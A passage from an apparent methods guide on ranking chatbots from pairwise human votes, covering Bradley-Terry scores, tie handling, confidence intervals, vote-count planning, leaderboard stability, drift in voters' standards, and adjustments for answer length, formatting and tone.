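A fitted model assumes that each agent stays the same, so LMSYS had split its GPT-4 entry by version. The March version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152, a gap that predicts a 57% win rate for the March version. LMSYS did not immediately conclude that users preferred the older version, because it had left Arena before many newer models arrived, and the voters or their requests might have changed since then. LMSYS put the March version back on the site to collect new votes, including some from direct battles with the June version.

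Running updates are still useful when the data may change. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, point out that a running score can follow such a change because it never settles. A score fitted to all the votes settles on the true value if there is one, but adapts poorly if that value moves. A company could reasonably keep a running score to watch a live assistant for sudden changes, and use a fitted score for a test with fixed agents. It need not write the fitting program itself, because LMArena has released the free software behind its leaderboards, as announced in *Arena-Rank*. The software fits the basic model and can add terms for features such as an answer's style.

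### Ways to treat ties

The Bradley-Terry formula gives only the chances of a win and a loss, which add up to 1, so it doesn't account for ties. In 2023, LMSYS counted each tie as half a win and half a loss, and *CoArena* does the same. This keeps every vote but pulls scores closer together, as in the drop from 70 to 56 points.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, measured this effect on pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes each. The 10th percentile of the stronger model's lead over an even split was 13.3 percentage points with ties dropped, 10.5 with ties counted as half, and 9.3 under a deliberately pessimistic rule that counts every tie against one of the two models. Such a rule is a useful stress test. Model A's win rate would be 48% if it lost all 40 of its undecided votes and 68% if it won them all.

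Statisticians worked out ways to include ties in the model itself more than half a century ago. In the version that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, a voter perceives some difference between the two answers and calls a tie if it falls below a threshold. Write a for 10^(score of A / 400), b for the same expression with B's score, and ν for the tie parameter, which is 1 if nobody ever calls a tie and grows with the threshold. Then:

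P(A wins) = a / (a + νb)

P(B wins) = b / (νa + b)

The rest of the probability goes to a tie. Davidson's model of 1970 instead makes a tie a third outcome with a weight of its own:

P(A wins) = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

Here ν is 0 if ties never happen. In both models, ties are most likely between agents with equal scores, but the models give different score gaps even for a single pair. In Davidson's model, the odds of a win against a loss are a to b, so ties do not affect A's lead over the reference. In Rao and Kupper's model, ties reduce that lead.

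| Treatment of A's 40 undecided votes | Basis | A's lead over the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Drop all of them | 96 wins in 160 | 70 points |
| Davidson model, all as ties | 96 wins to 64 losses | 70 points |
| Rao-Kupper model, all as ties | Threshold fitted to 40 ties | 59 points |
| Drop "both are bad", count ties as half | 111 wins in 190 | 59 points |
| Count all of them as half | 116 wins in 200 | 56 points |
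| Count all of them against A | 96 wins in 200 | −14 points |

When a test has many agents, ties affect their scores in Davidson's model. If two agents tie unusually often, the fit moves their scores closer together.

A single ν for every pair describes votes only crudely, because some pairs of agents tie far more often than their scores suggest. Giving each pair its own ν would take thousands of parameters on a large site, since 129 models make 8,256 pairs. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a factored tie model, which gives each chatbot a few parameters and combines those of two chatbots into a tie tendency for the pair. The number of parameters then grows with the number of chatbots rather than the number of pairs.

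The factored model fitted the Arena votes clearly better than a single tie parameter did. On votes not used for fitting, the gains were smaller and mixed, with signs of overfitting, where a model fits accidents of its data. The ranking hardly changed. Bakshi and colleagues found much the same with a simpler approach. They let the chance of a tie and the effect of a score gap depend on how closely two models are related, which improved predictions of new votes by about 0.1%, nearly all of it from the tie terms.

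For a team with six models, these results favor a simple scoring method. A tie model is worth adding if the team wants to predict how often users will see no difference between two agents, but it is unlikely to change which agent comes first.

### Does a draw mean that two agents are equal?

Both classical tie models assume that ties are linked to how close two agents are in quality, and counting a tie as half a win also moves their scores closer together. Tang and colleagues questioned this link in October 2025, suspecting that a tie depends more on the request than on the agents. If someone asks for the capital of France, nearly every agent gives the same correct answer, so a tie between a strong agent and a weak one doesn't show that they are equally good.

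The researchers used three public datasets from Arena: 106,000 battles between text models, 24,000 between search agents and 30,000 between models that handle images. Draws made up roughly 30 to 40% of each. They went through the battles in order, predicting each outcome from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They ran each of four rating systems twice, once updating after every battle and once skipping the updates after draws. In both runs, they still predicted the outcomes of all battles, including draws.

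Skipping the updates for draws improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and system. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for a running version of Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 (which also tracks how uncertain each rating is) and 0.5% for TrueSkill (which was designed to match players on Xbox Live). The absolute gains were small. Bradley-Terry's accuracy on search agents, for example, rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random brought no improvement, so the gain did not come just from using fewer votes. The systems also predicted draws better at any given accuracy on wins and losses, so they were not just trading accuracy on draws for accuracy on wins.

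To find out what leads to draws, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 requests from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were more common on requests rated 0 for difficulty (risk ratio 1.37) and on those rated 0 for subjectivity, meaning highly objective ones (1.35). A ratio of 1.37 would raise a draw rate of 35% to 48%. The gap between the two models' ratings made hardly any difference. Draws were slightly rarer only in the 10% of battles with the widest gaps, with ratios between 0.89 and 0.96.

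These results count against treating each draw as evidence that two ratings should move together. They are weaker evidence against modelling ties, because the experiment did not include the Davidson or Rao-Kupper model. The closest system tested was TrueSkill, which predicts a draw within a built-in margin, and it gained least from skipping draws. This is consistent with the crude half-win rule being the main fault, although Glicko-2 has no such margin and gained almost as little. All four systems update ratings after every battle, so the gains may not carry over to a model that fits all the votes at once.

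Lee's figures, by contrast, suggest that ties are more common when two models are closely matched. Among Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, the median tie rate was 11.4%. It was 21.1% among the subset of those pairs in which neither model won more than 60% of the decisive votes. Across all pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, the correlation between the tie rate and the size of the lead was −0.575.

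Both findings can be true. In a single battle, the request may largely decide whether the voter sees a difference, so the two models' ratings help little in predicting a draw. Over hundreds of battles between the same two models, easy and hard requests average out, and the effect of the models' closeness becomes visible in the tie rate. The studies may also have counted different votes. Lee's median is about a third of the share of draws in Tang and colleagues' data, which suggests that Lee counted only ties, while Tang and colleagues also counted "both are bad" votes. If so, the link Tang and colleagues found between draws and easy requests may understate the link for ordinary ties, since voters presumably reject both answers more often on hard requests.

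Similar answers are another source of ties. Bakshi and colleagues found that 44% of votes between versions of one model were ties, compared with 35% between unrelated models. The difference remained in most comparisons of pairs with similar score gaps. Pairs whose answers used similar wording also tied more often. This supports the factored model's central idea that the chance of a tie depends on the pair as well as on the gap between scores.

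The cause of a tie matters less for the team's decision than for a rating system. If many of a bank's customers ask about opening hours and both assistants answer correctly, a new assistant will make no difference to those customers. Dropping their votes would overstate the benefit of switching. Counting each tie as half a win is therefore a sensible main rule for a team that wants to know how much its users would gain. The win rate without ties is worth reporting too, because it shows how A does when voters see a difference. The team can also report easy factual requests separately.

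### Why two bad answers are not a tie

A vote of "both are bad" measures the answers against a standard, unlike a tie. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes this standard as a threshold, the quality an answer must reach before the voter accepts it. A voter rejects both answers when even the better one falls short. In the boiler example, two letters that cite the wrong law would both fall short, even if one were much better written.

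In the 1.8 million Arena battles from May 2023 to August 2024 that Chen and colleagues examined, 18.7% of votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". The total, 35.7%, is within the range of draws that Tang and colleagues reported.

*CoArena* records "both unacceptable" as a separate label because it judges quality, but counts it as a tie in the rating because the voter has stated no preference. That is a reasonable way to calculate a rating, but a voter who rejects both answers may well prefer one of them, and the button doesn't record this. Chen and colleagues found evidence of such unrecorded preferences while studying how voters' standards rise over time. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes grew by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of decisive votes fell by 1.62 points and the share of ties hardly moved. Voters who would once have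 picked the less bad answer seem to have increasingly rejected both.

The choice can affect other results too. Bakshi and colleagues' multiplier for versions of the same model was 1.21 when they fitted Davidson's model to every undecided vote, and 1.43 when they counted only plain ties.

Merging ties with votes of "both are bad" can also hide a result that the team should act on. Suppose a second test ends with 96 wins, 64 losses, 10 ties and 30 votes of "both are bad". Its win rates are again 60% and 58%, and every row of the table gives the same lead except the one that treats ties and "both are bad" differently. But voters found neither answer acceptable in 15% of the battles, compared with 5% in the first test. The team might simply switch to A after the first test, but after the second it should read those 30 conversations before deciding, because A may fail on a kind of request that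 the present assistant can't handle either.

Voters rejected A's answer in at least 5% of battles, the share that ended in a "both are bad" vote. The true figure may be higher, because a vote counts as a loss when A's answer is unacceptable and the reference's is good. The share of "both are bad" votes also depends on the opponent, since a stronger reference would answer well in more of the battles where A fails. The team can therefore compare this share between candidates only if they faced the same reference over the same period, on similar requests. To learn how often A fails regardless of the opponent, the team would have to ask voters a separate question about each answer.

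The team should publish all four counts for every pair of agents, with the tie rule beside each win rate or score. For agent A, a full entry would be "96 wins, 64 losses, 30 ties, 10 both bad; win rate 58% with undecided votes counted as half". A reader who prefers another rule can work out any row of the table from those counts. Someone who sees only "60%" can't tell whether voters were undecided in 40 battles or in 120, or how often they rejected both answers.

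## How far a measured lead can be trusted

Agent A won 96 of its 160 decisive votes against the reference model, or 60%. If the team repeated the test with the same agents and the same kind of users, it would probably get a somewhat different figure, because other people would turn up with other requests. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It comes from a procedure that, over many repeated tests, would capture the true win rate 95% of the time. For a win rate p from n independent votes, the interval is roughly:

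p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For A, that is 60% plus or minus 7.6 percentage points, or about 52% to 68%. On the rating scale, A's lead of 70 points could be anywhere from 17 to 128. The team has good evidence that A beats the reference, but the size of the lead is very uncertain.

Counting the 40 undecided votes as half gives A a win rate of 58%, with an interval of 52% to 64%. This interval is narrower but its centre is closer to 50%, so the evidence for a lead is about equally strong under either way of counting. Suppose the team had planned to switch if a candidate won at least 55% by this measure. A's 58% meets that threshold, but its true rate may still be below 55%. If votes split in the same proportions, the team would need about 830 battles instead of 200 to put the whole interval above 55%.

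### How many votes to collect

The team can work out the size of the test beforehand if it decides on the smallest lead it cares about. It also has to choose the test's power, which is the chance of getting a significant result when a lead of that size really exists. For 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, the number of decisive votes is:

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

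Here p is the true win rate. Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. Undecided votes increase the number of battles needed, so the table covers two undecided rates, the 20% in A's test and the 35.7% in the Arena votes described earlier.

| True win rate | Lead in points | Decisive votes | Battles, 20% undecided | Battles, 35.7% undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 194 | 243 | 302 |
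| 55% | 35 | 783 | 979 | 1,218 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,904 | 6,130 | 7,627 |

The team has 3,000 battles for five candidates. If it uses them all against the reference, each candidate gets about 480 decisive votes, enough to detect a true win rate of 56.4% with 80% power. A candidate whose true win rate is 55% would show a significant lead only 59% of the time. The mixed design gives each candidate about 240 decisive votes against the reference, which raises the detectable win rate to 59%. A 7-point gap at the top of a public leaderboard corresponds to an expected win rate of 51%, and confirming it in direct battles would take about 19,000 decisive votes.

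The more candidates a team tests, the more likely it is that at least one will show a large lead by chance. If five candidates were all exactly as good as the reference and each had 160 decisive votes, the best of them would still win about 55% of its votes on average. Holm's procedure, which is built into the software described in *evalci* (2026), is one way to correct for this. The team sorts the five results by p-value, the probability that two equal agents would produce a lead at least that large in either direction. The smallest p-value must be below 0.01 (0.05 divided by five), the next below 0.0125 (0.05 divided by four), and so on until one fails. A's p-value is about 0.011. If that is the smallest of the five, A narrowly fails the test, although its own interval excludes 50%.

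### How often real comparisons are close

Lee examined how often real comparisons need large numbers of votes, starting with 34 pairs of Arena models that had at least 200 decisive votes each. In the median pair, the stronger model won about 82% of them, a lead that 26 votes would detect. In six of the pairs, however, it won 60% or less, and a typical pair among these six needed about 500 votes. These figures are for 90% power, for which Lee gives a convenient shortcut:

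n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Here δ is the lead over an even split, so a 60% win rate gives a δ of 0.1. Close pairs also made up 14% of comparisons in a dataset of generated images and 41% of model pairs in a battle test for code. A team comparing a new version of its assistant with the current one should expect the two to be close.

Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes to estimate δ before planning the full test. In one example, the agent wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, which implies that the full test needs 731. But the interval around 56% runs from 42% to 70%, so the full test could need as few as 70 votes, or the agent might have no lead to detect. A pilot is useful for finding broken buttons and estimating how many votes will be undecided, but it is safer to base the size of the full test on the smallest lead that would change the decision.

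The team is unlikely to save many votes by choosing requests selectively. Lee proved that when a lead is spread evenly over all kinds of request, no way of dividing the votes among them does substantially better than following their natural proportions. When the lead comes from a few kinds of request, a first round of votes can find them and a second can concentrate on them. In replays of old votes, this did not help on Arena. On MT-Bench, it raised the average chance of detecting a difference only from 6.7% to 8.1%. Concentrating votes this way would also mean that the result no longer describes the requests users actually bring.

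Lee also argues that MT-Bench's curated questions make differences easier to detect, because results for the same pairs of models varied about 1.5 times as much from request to request on Arena as on MT-Bench. This evidence is weak because almost every Arena request gets only one vote for a given pair, so its win rate can only be 0% or 100%, which alone inflates the variation. The stronger model's typical lead was also slightly smaller on MT-Bench, where its median win rate was 78.5%.

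A test that finds no significant lead has not shown that two agents are equal, which is Lee's main warning. We can conclude that they are within 5 percentage points of an even split only if the whole confidence interval lies between 45% and 55%. That takes at least 385 decisive votes, even if they split exactly in half.

### Intervals for many agents

The simple formula for an interval works for one pair of agents. In a Bradley-Terry fit, each score depends on many pairs, so testers often use a bootstrap instead. A program draws a random sample from the recorded votes, as large as the original set, putting each vote back after drawing it. Some votes appear several times and others not at all. The program refits the scores to this sample and repeats the process hundreds of times. The middle 95% of an agent's refitted scores form its interval. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), on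 speech systems for Indian languages, describes a ranking that uses 500 such samples.

LMSYS tried both the bootstrap and the sandwich estimator, a formula whose confidence intervals remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry model does not describe the votes exactly. It chose the sandwich estimator because its intervals were narrower when there were many votes. LMArena also replaced the bootstrap with a direct formula in its newer software, partly for speed.

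The speech ranking places one system above another only if their intervals do not overlap. This rule is cautious because two scores with margins of 20 points each must differ by more than 40 points, while the margin for their difference is only about 28 points if the errors are independent. A gap of 30 points would therefore be significant even though the intervals overlap. When a decision depends on two particular agents, the team should calculate an interval for the gap itself.

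### When the same people vote many times

In their basic form, all these methods treat each vote as independent, but votes from one person are not, because someone who likes short answers will keep favouring the agent that writes them. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students each compared 20 pairs of short stories by GPT-5 and GPT-4o, and preferred GPT-5's story in 60.0% of the 140 judgments. Treating these judgments as independent would give an interval of about 52% to 68%, the same as agent A's. The paper's statistical model, which allowed for differences between readers and between story pairs, gave an interval of 43.4% to 77.5%. Over the whole study, which also included two models from DeepSeek, one reader chose the reasoning model's story 80% of the time and another 36.7%.

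A rough formula gives the size of the problem. If each person casts m votes and any two votes by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose 16 colleagues cast ten votes each in A's test, with a correlation of 0.1. The factor is 1.9, so the 160 votes carry as much information as 84 independent ones. A's interval widens to between 49.5% and 70.5%, and its lead is no longer significant.

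To fix this, the bootstrap can draw voters instead of votes, taking all of a person's votes whenever it draws that person. *evalci* offers this kind of resampling for any grouped data. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compared several methods, and only intervals that allowed for grouping captured the true value as often as they should. By contrast, the bootstrap in *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video models, resamples 2,696 single votes from just seven people. Its intervals indicate how the ranking might change with more votes from those seven, but they are probably too narrow for viewers in general. Even resampling voters is unreliable with so few people, and the only real solution is to recruit more.

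Large public sites are less exposed to this, but it can still affect them. By January 2024, LMSYS had collected 243,329 votes from 90,051 users, an average of fewer than three each. But in the Arena votes that Chen and colleagues studied, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the total. Lee found no sign that dependence between votes mattered on Arena, but checked only for repeated requests, not repeated voters, and repeated requests are very rare within a pair of models.

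### Arena's rank spread

A single rank doesn't show this uncertainty. Since November 2025, Arena has listed each score with a raw rank, which follows the order of the scores, and a rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow.

- A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own.
- Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own.

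Suppose the team has three candidates with these scores:

| Agent | Score | 95% interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,070 | 1,040 to 1,100 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| B | 1,020 | 990 to 1,050 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 1,005 | 975 to 1,035 | 3 | 2 to 3 |

B could be first, because its interval overlaps A's, or last, because its interval also overlaps C's. C cannot be first, because A's whole interval is above C's.

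Arena describes two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. In this example, A and C would be tied because both could be second, even though their intervals do not overlap. A can be second only if B passes it, and C can be second only if it passes B. Scores and intervals are therefore better than rank spreads for comparing two particular models.

The rank that LMSYS described in 2024 was only the best end of this range, so several models could share first place. LMSYS based it on a joint interval for all the models, designed so that, with 95% probability, no model received a rank worse than its true one. Separate 95% intervals offer less protection, since on a leaderboard of 427 models, about 21 intervals would miss the true score.

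### Could a few votes change the winner?

An interval describes how a score would vary with a different random sample of votes. The published order may also depend on a few particular votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, using 57,477 human votes from Arena. They estimated how much removing each vote would change the gap between two closely ranked models, then removed the most influential votes and refitted all the scores to check whether the order actually changed.

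Huang and colleagues found that removing just two votes from Arena's data changed the top model. The top two models were preview versions of GPT-4 with almost equal scores, and in both votes one of them had lost to a far weaker model. When the models were ranked by their confidence intervals, as Arena then did, 29 votes had to be removed to change which models were in first place. Removing votes at random had much less effect. The same model stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials that each dropped 1% of the votes, or about 575.

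Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the method to added and reversed votes and applied it to seven datasets, two of them from sport. On much the same Arena votes, reversing three or removing five changed the leader. Adding nine also did so, even when each new vote had to go to the higher-scoring model. They also ran a stricter test at one place in each ranking, where the lower model had to overtake the upper one by enough that their intervals no longer overlapped. This took 13 times as many changes on average. At 22nd place on Arena, it took 19 removals instead of two. Up to 30 random changes hardly affected the overall order.

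Both studies could miss smaller sets of decisive votes, because they use approximations to choose which votes to change. But the changes in ranking they report are real, since they refitted the scores each time. For a single pair, suppose A leads the reference by 96 votes to 64. Removing 32 of A's wins would level the score, and so would reversing 16. With n votes, a lead that is only just statistically significant is about 1.96 × √n votes, which is 25 votes out of 160 (16%) but 1,960 out of a million (0.2%). In a very large test, even a statistically significant lead can therefore depend on a tiny share of the votes, so a small percentage is not in itself a sign of bad data.

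Removing two votes changed the leader mainly because the top models were practically level. After Huang and colleagues removed all of the second-placed model's battles, changing the leader took 38 removals. Intervals and rank spreads already show when a race is this close. The worst-case figures matter more where someone may be voting to move a model up or down, since a manipulator does not choose votes at random.

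The method is most useful to the team for choosing which votes to read. The team can read the 20 votes that contribute most to A's lead and check for copied requests, broken answers or many votes from one colleague. It should exclude a vote only under a rule from its original plan, because removing odd-looking losses after seeing the score would favour whichever agent the team prefers.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also removed whole models from the Arena data. Removing the most influential one, which had taken part in 6% of the battles, changed the rank of 28 others, one of them by ten places. In a Bradley-Terry fit, an agent's score depends partly on which other agents are in the test. A win rate from direct battles with the reference does not, which is another reason to publish it beside the fitted scores.

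### How voters' standards change

More votes narrow the interval, but they don't correct for changes in the voters between tests. Chen and colleagues looked for such changes in the Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept the 106 of 129 models that should have stayed the same throughout: 33 dated versions and 73 models with fixed open weights. They excluded the other 23 because companies could point those names to newer models. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs. They compared each pair's results only with the same pair's results at other times, so a difference between dates could not come from comparing different models.

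Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose in every one of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The rise of 1.71 percentage points a month mentioned earlier was therefore not a product of averaging over many pairs.

The choice between two answers was steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes had a trend of 0.00 points a month, with a 95% interval of −1.9 to 1.9 points for the total change over the 7.4 months of data. During 2023, its share fell as much as 9.4 points below its starting level, then settled 4 to 6 points below it from December. Only 8% of the votes date from 2023, and they cover a small set of early models, so the fall may mean little, but the evidence for a stable order comes from 2024.

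Chen and colleagues then tested other possible reasons for the rise in "both are bad" votes.

| Possible reason | Votes compared | Rise per month |
|---|---|---|
| Harder requests | Similar language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 points |
| Harder requests | Easy English requests with one message | 1.30 points |
| Companies ran the models differently | Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 points |
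| Companies ran the models differently | Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 points |
| Changes to Arena's page | Periods between changes | 1.03 to 2.61 points |
| Different voters | Same voter over time | 1.90 points |
| Different voters | Same voter, same pair of models | 2.30 points |

The rise persisted in every comparison. Newcomers also became stricter, with the share of first votes that were "both are bad" rising 1.25 points for each later month of arrival. Seeing a strong model in one battle did not make voters harsher in the next. These results suggest that people's standards rise slowly as they get used to better AI.

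The evidence that voters changed is strong but incomplete. The data contain labels for the requests but no text, so people may have started asking harder questions in ways that the labels miss. Each "voter" is an internet address, which several people can share. The votes also can't show whether people demanded more or read more carefully. The models on Arena improved at an almost constant rate over the period, so anything else that grew steadily would fit the data equally well. The figures end in August 2024, so they don't show how fast standards are changing now.

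Shares of "both are bad" votes from different dates cannot be compared. Across all of Arena's battles, the share was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though a model from the later battles would be expected to beat one from the earlier battles 78% of the time. A company that tracked one unchanged assistant by this share would conclude that it was getting worse.

The drift can also shrink a lead. Suppose A keeps winning 60% of its decisive votes, but the share of decisive votes falls by 1.62 percentage points a month, as it did on Arena. In a year, the share of undecided votes rises from 20% to about 39%. If undecided votes count as half a win, A's win rate drops from 58% to 56%, and its lead falls from 56 rating points to 42. A comparison between dates should therefore include the win rate without undecided votes, which stays at 60% in this example.

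### Using the reference to link two rounds

Chen and colleagues found that unchanged models can also correct for the drift. They studied 18 models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. "Both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of them, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. For each model, the researchers estimated the monthly change from pairs that did not include it and subtracted that from the model's own results, which reduced the average rise to 0.19 points. Because the correction used none of the model's own votes, this reduction is good evidence that most of the drift was common to all the models.

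A team that tests new candidates every six months can compare them across rounds by including the same unchanged reference each time and measuring each candidate's lead over it. Suppose A leads the reference by 70 points in June, and a new candidate, F, leads it by 100 points in December. The best estimate is that F is 30 points better than A. With the reference set at 1,000 in both rounds, A scores 1,070 and F scores 1,100. If the team had set a different model at 1,000 in December, scores from the two rounds could not be compared.

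The estimate is not very precise because it combines the chance errors of both rounds. With 160 decisive votes in each round, the 30-point estimate has a margin of error of about 78 points either way. If A also competes in the December round, 160 decisive votes directly between A and F reduce that margin to about 54 points. The previous winner is therefore worth keeping for one more round, along with the reference.

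Keeping both also gives the team an unchanged pair, A and the reference, which it needs for tracking the share of "both are bad" votes. Since neither agent has changed, any change in that share beyond chance must come from the voters, their requests or the setup. In battles between F and the reference, it could also come from F. To measure a rise from 5% to 9% to within 2 percentage points, the team needs about 1,250 battles in each round.

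A measured lead can change when the mix of requests changes, even if the reference model stays fixed. Suppose agent A wins 70% of its decisive votes against the reference on writing and 45% on code. If writing accounts for 60% of those votes in June and code for the rest, A wins 60% overall and leads by 70 rating points. If writing accounts for only 30% in December, A wins 52.5% and leads by 17 points, although neither A nor the reference has changed and voters judge each kind of request as before.

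The team can correct for this by calculating a win rate for each kind of request and weighting both rounds by the same mix, for example June's. This corrects only for differences the team has recorded, and requests can get longer or harder within a category. The team can check for other changes using the direct battles between A and the reference. If A's lead still differs between the rounds by more than chance would explain after the weighting, something else about the requests, the voters or the setup has changed, and the team should not compare F's lead in December with A's in June.

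## What sways voters and what they overlook

More votes make agent A's lead over the reference model more certain, but they don't show why voters preferred A. Its advice may have been better, but voters may also have liked its longer answers, neat headings or friendly tone, and they may have missed its mistakes. A clear layout is part of a good assistant, so a team that wants people to enjoy using theirs has no reason to discount it. If customers will act on the answers, the team also needs to know whether the answers are right.

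### Adjusting for length and formatting

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked higher on Chatbot Arena than many people expected, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tested whether the presentation of the answers was responsible. It introduced style control, which adds four measurements of each answer to the Bradley-Terry model: its length in tokens (the word fragments that models process) and its numbers of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. For each of these, LMSYS calculated a relative difference between the two answers:

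difference = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

By this measure, answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. LMSYS then rescaled the differences so that one unit is a standard deviation, roughly a typical difference between two answers on the site. The full model is:

log-odds that A wins = (score of A − score of B) + g₁ × length + g₂ × lists + g₃ × headers + g₄ × bold

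The fit estimates the scores and the four coefficients together, as it does with Arena's corrections for side and organisation. The adjusted scores predict how people would vote if the two answers had the same length and formatting.

Length mattered most by far, with a coefficient of 0.249. If two models are otherwise equal, the one whose answer is longer by one standard deviation wins about 56% of the time, an advantage of 43 rating points. The coefficients for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019) each correspond to 3 to 5 points. When LMSYS left length out of the model, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 and the one for bold text to 0.056. Longer answers usually contain more formatting, so these coefficients then included part of the effect of length.

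The adjustment changed some models' ranks a lot. Three of these models started in sixth place because models could share a rank at the time.

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
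| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

When rankings on hard requests were adjusted for presentation, GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to share first place. Presentation therefore explains much of the puzzling original ranking, though ChatGPT-4o-latest ranked first with or without the adjustment.

### What an adjusted score means

Suppose A's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the reference's. With LMSYS's coefficient, length would account for 43 points of A's 70-point lead, leaving 27 points and a predicted win rate of 54%. Whether that is a fairer figure depends on what the extra length contains. In the boiler example, one letter to the landlord might be longer because it repeats the complaint, and another because it includes the deadline for repairs. Style control applies the same average coefficient to both, so it discounts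 the useful detail as well as the repetition.

LMSYS recognised that votes alone can't separate the effect of an answer's length from the effect of its quality. A step-by-step explanation, for example, can make an answer to a reasoning problem both longer and better.

Votes on search agents suggest that people want length mainly where it is useful. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,000 votes from the part of Chatbot Arena where agents search the web before they answer. The length coefficient was 0.334 over all requests but only 0.156 for simple factual lookups. If voters simply took length for quality, the effect would probably be similar for both.

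In August 2025 Arena stopped applying style control by default on its search leaderboard, after noticing that style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat. It returned to the plain Bradley-Terry score while it studied the difference.

On compar:IA, the French government's site, length influenced votes less than bold text or varied vocabulary did. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 decisive votes on answers in French. Their full model covered formatting, length and several features of the language. One standard deviation more bold text raised an answer's odds of winning by 11%, and the same increase in length raised them by 8%. A more varied vocabulary, measured as the share of different words in a moving window of 50, raised them by 17%. These figures aren't directly comparable with LMSYS's, because Zilinskas and colleagues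 used absolute differences between the answers. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to apply one site's coefficients to another.

The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places. Adding length and language to a statistical model that used only formatting raised the share of votes it classified correctly only from 63.5% to 64.2%. Many models on a leaderboard have similar scores, so a small correction can reorder them without explaining many more votes. Zilinskas and colleagues also compared the adjusted rankings with outside benchmarks and found no sign that the adjustment made the rankings a better measure of capability. They recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side to show how much the order depends on presentation.

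The team would struggle to make its own adjustment for length from 160 decisive votes. Its estimate of the length effect would have a margin of error of about 55 points, larger than the whole effect on Chatbot Arena. If A's answers were longer by about the same amount in every battle, no number of votes would separate the effect of their length from that of A's other qualities.

An experiment can measure the effect of formatting better. In a separate set of battles, the team could remove the bold text and headers from a random half of A's answers and see how far A's win rate falls. Because the words stay the same, any difference beyond chance comes from the formatting. LMSYS planned randomised trials for length as well, but those are harder to design because shortening an answer usually removes some of its content.

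### Tone

The first version of style control left out tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from April 2025, partly addressed this by using a language model to label the tone of each chatbot's answers on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which LMArena attributed to users who had asked for that tone with requests such as "Roast me".

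These win rates compare answers from different models, so part of the 64% may reflect which models write cheerfully. When LMArena accounted for the model, length and formatting, no tone had a coefficient larger than 0.043 in either direction, compared with 0.238 for length. Some rankings still changed noticeably, with Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick falling and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rising.

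None of these adjustments accounts for how confident an answer sounds. An agent can state a false deadline in a neutral sentence with no bold text, and style control will make the same adjustment as if the deadline were true.

### Mistakes that readers miss

Two older experiments show how confident writing can hide mistakes. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used hidden instructions to make models answer either very assertively or very cautiously. Crowdworkers, who were told to look claims up on Wikipedia or Google, then marked the factual errors. The researchers carefully checked a smaller sample of about 60 answers per tone themselves.

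| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers found an error in | Researchers found an error in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Very assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

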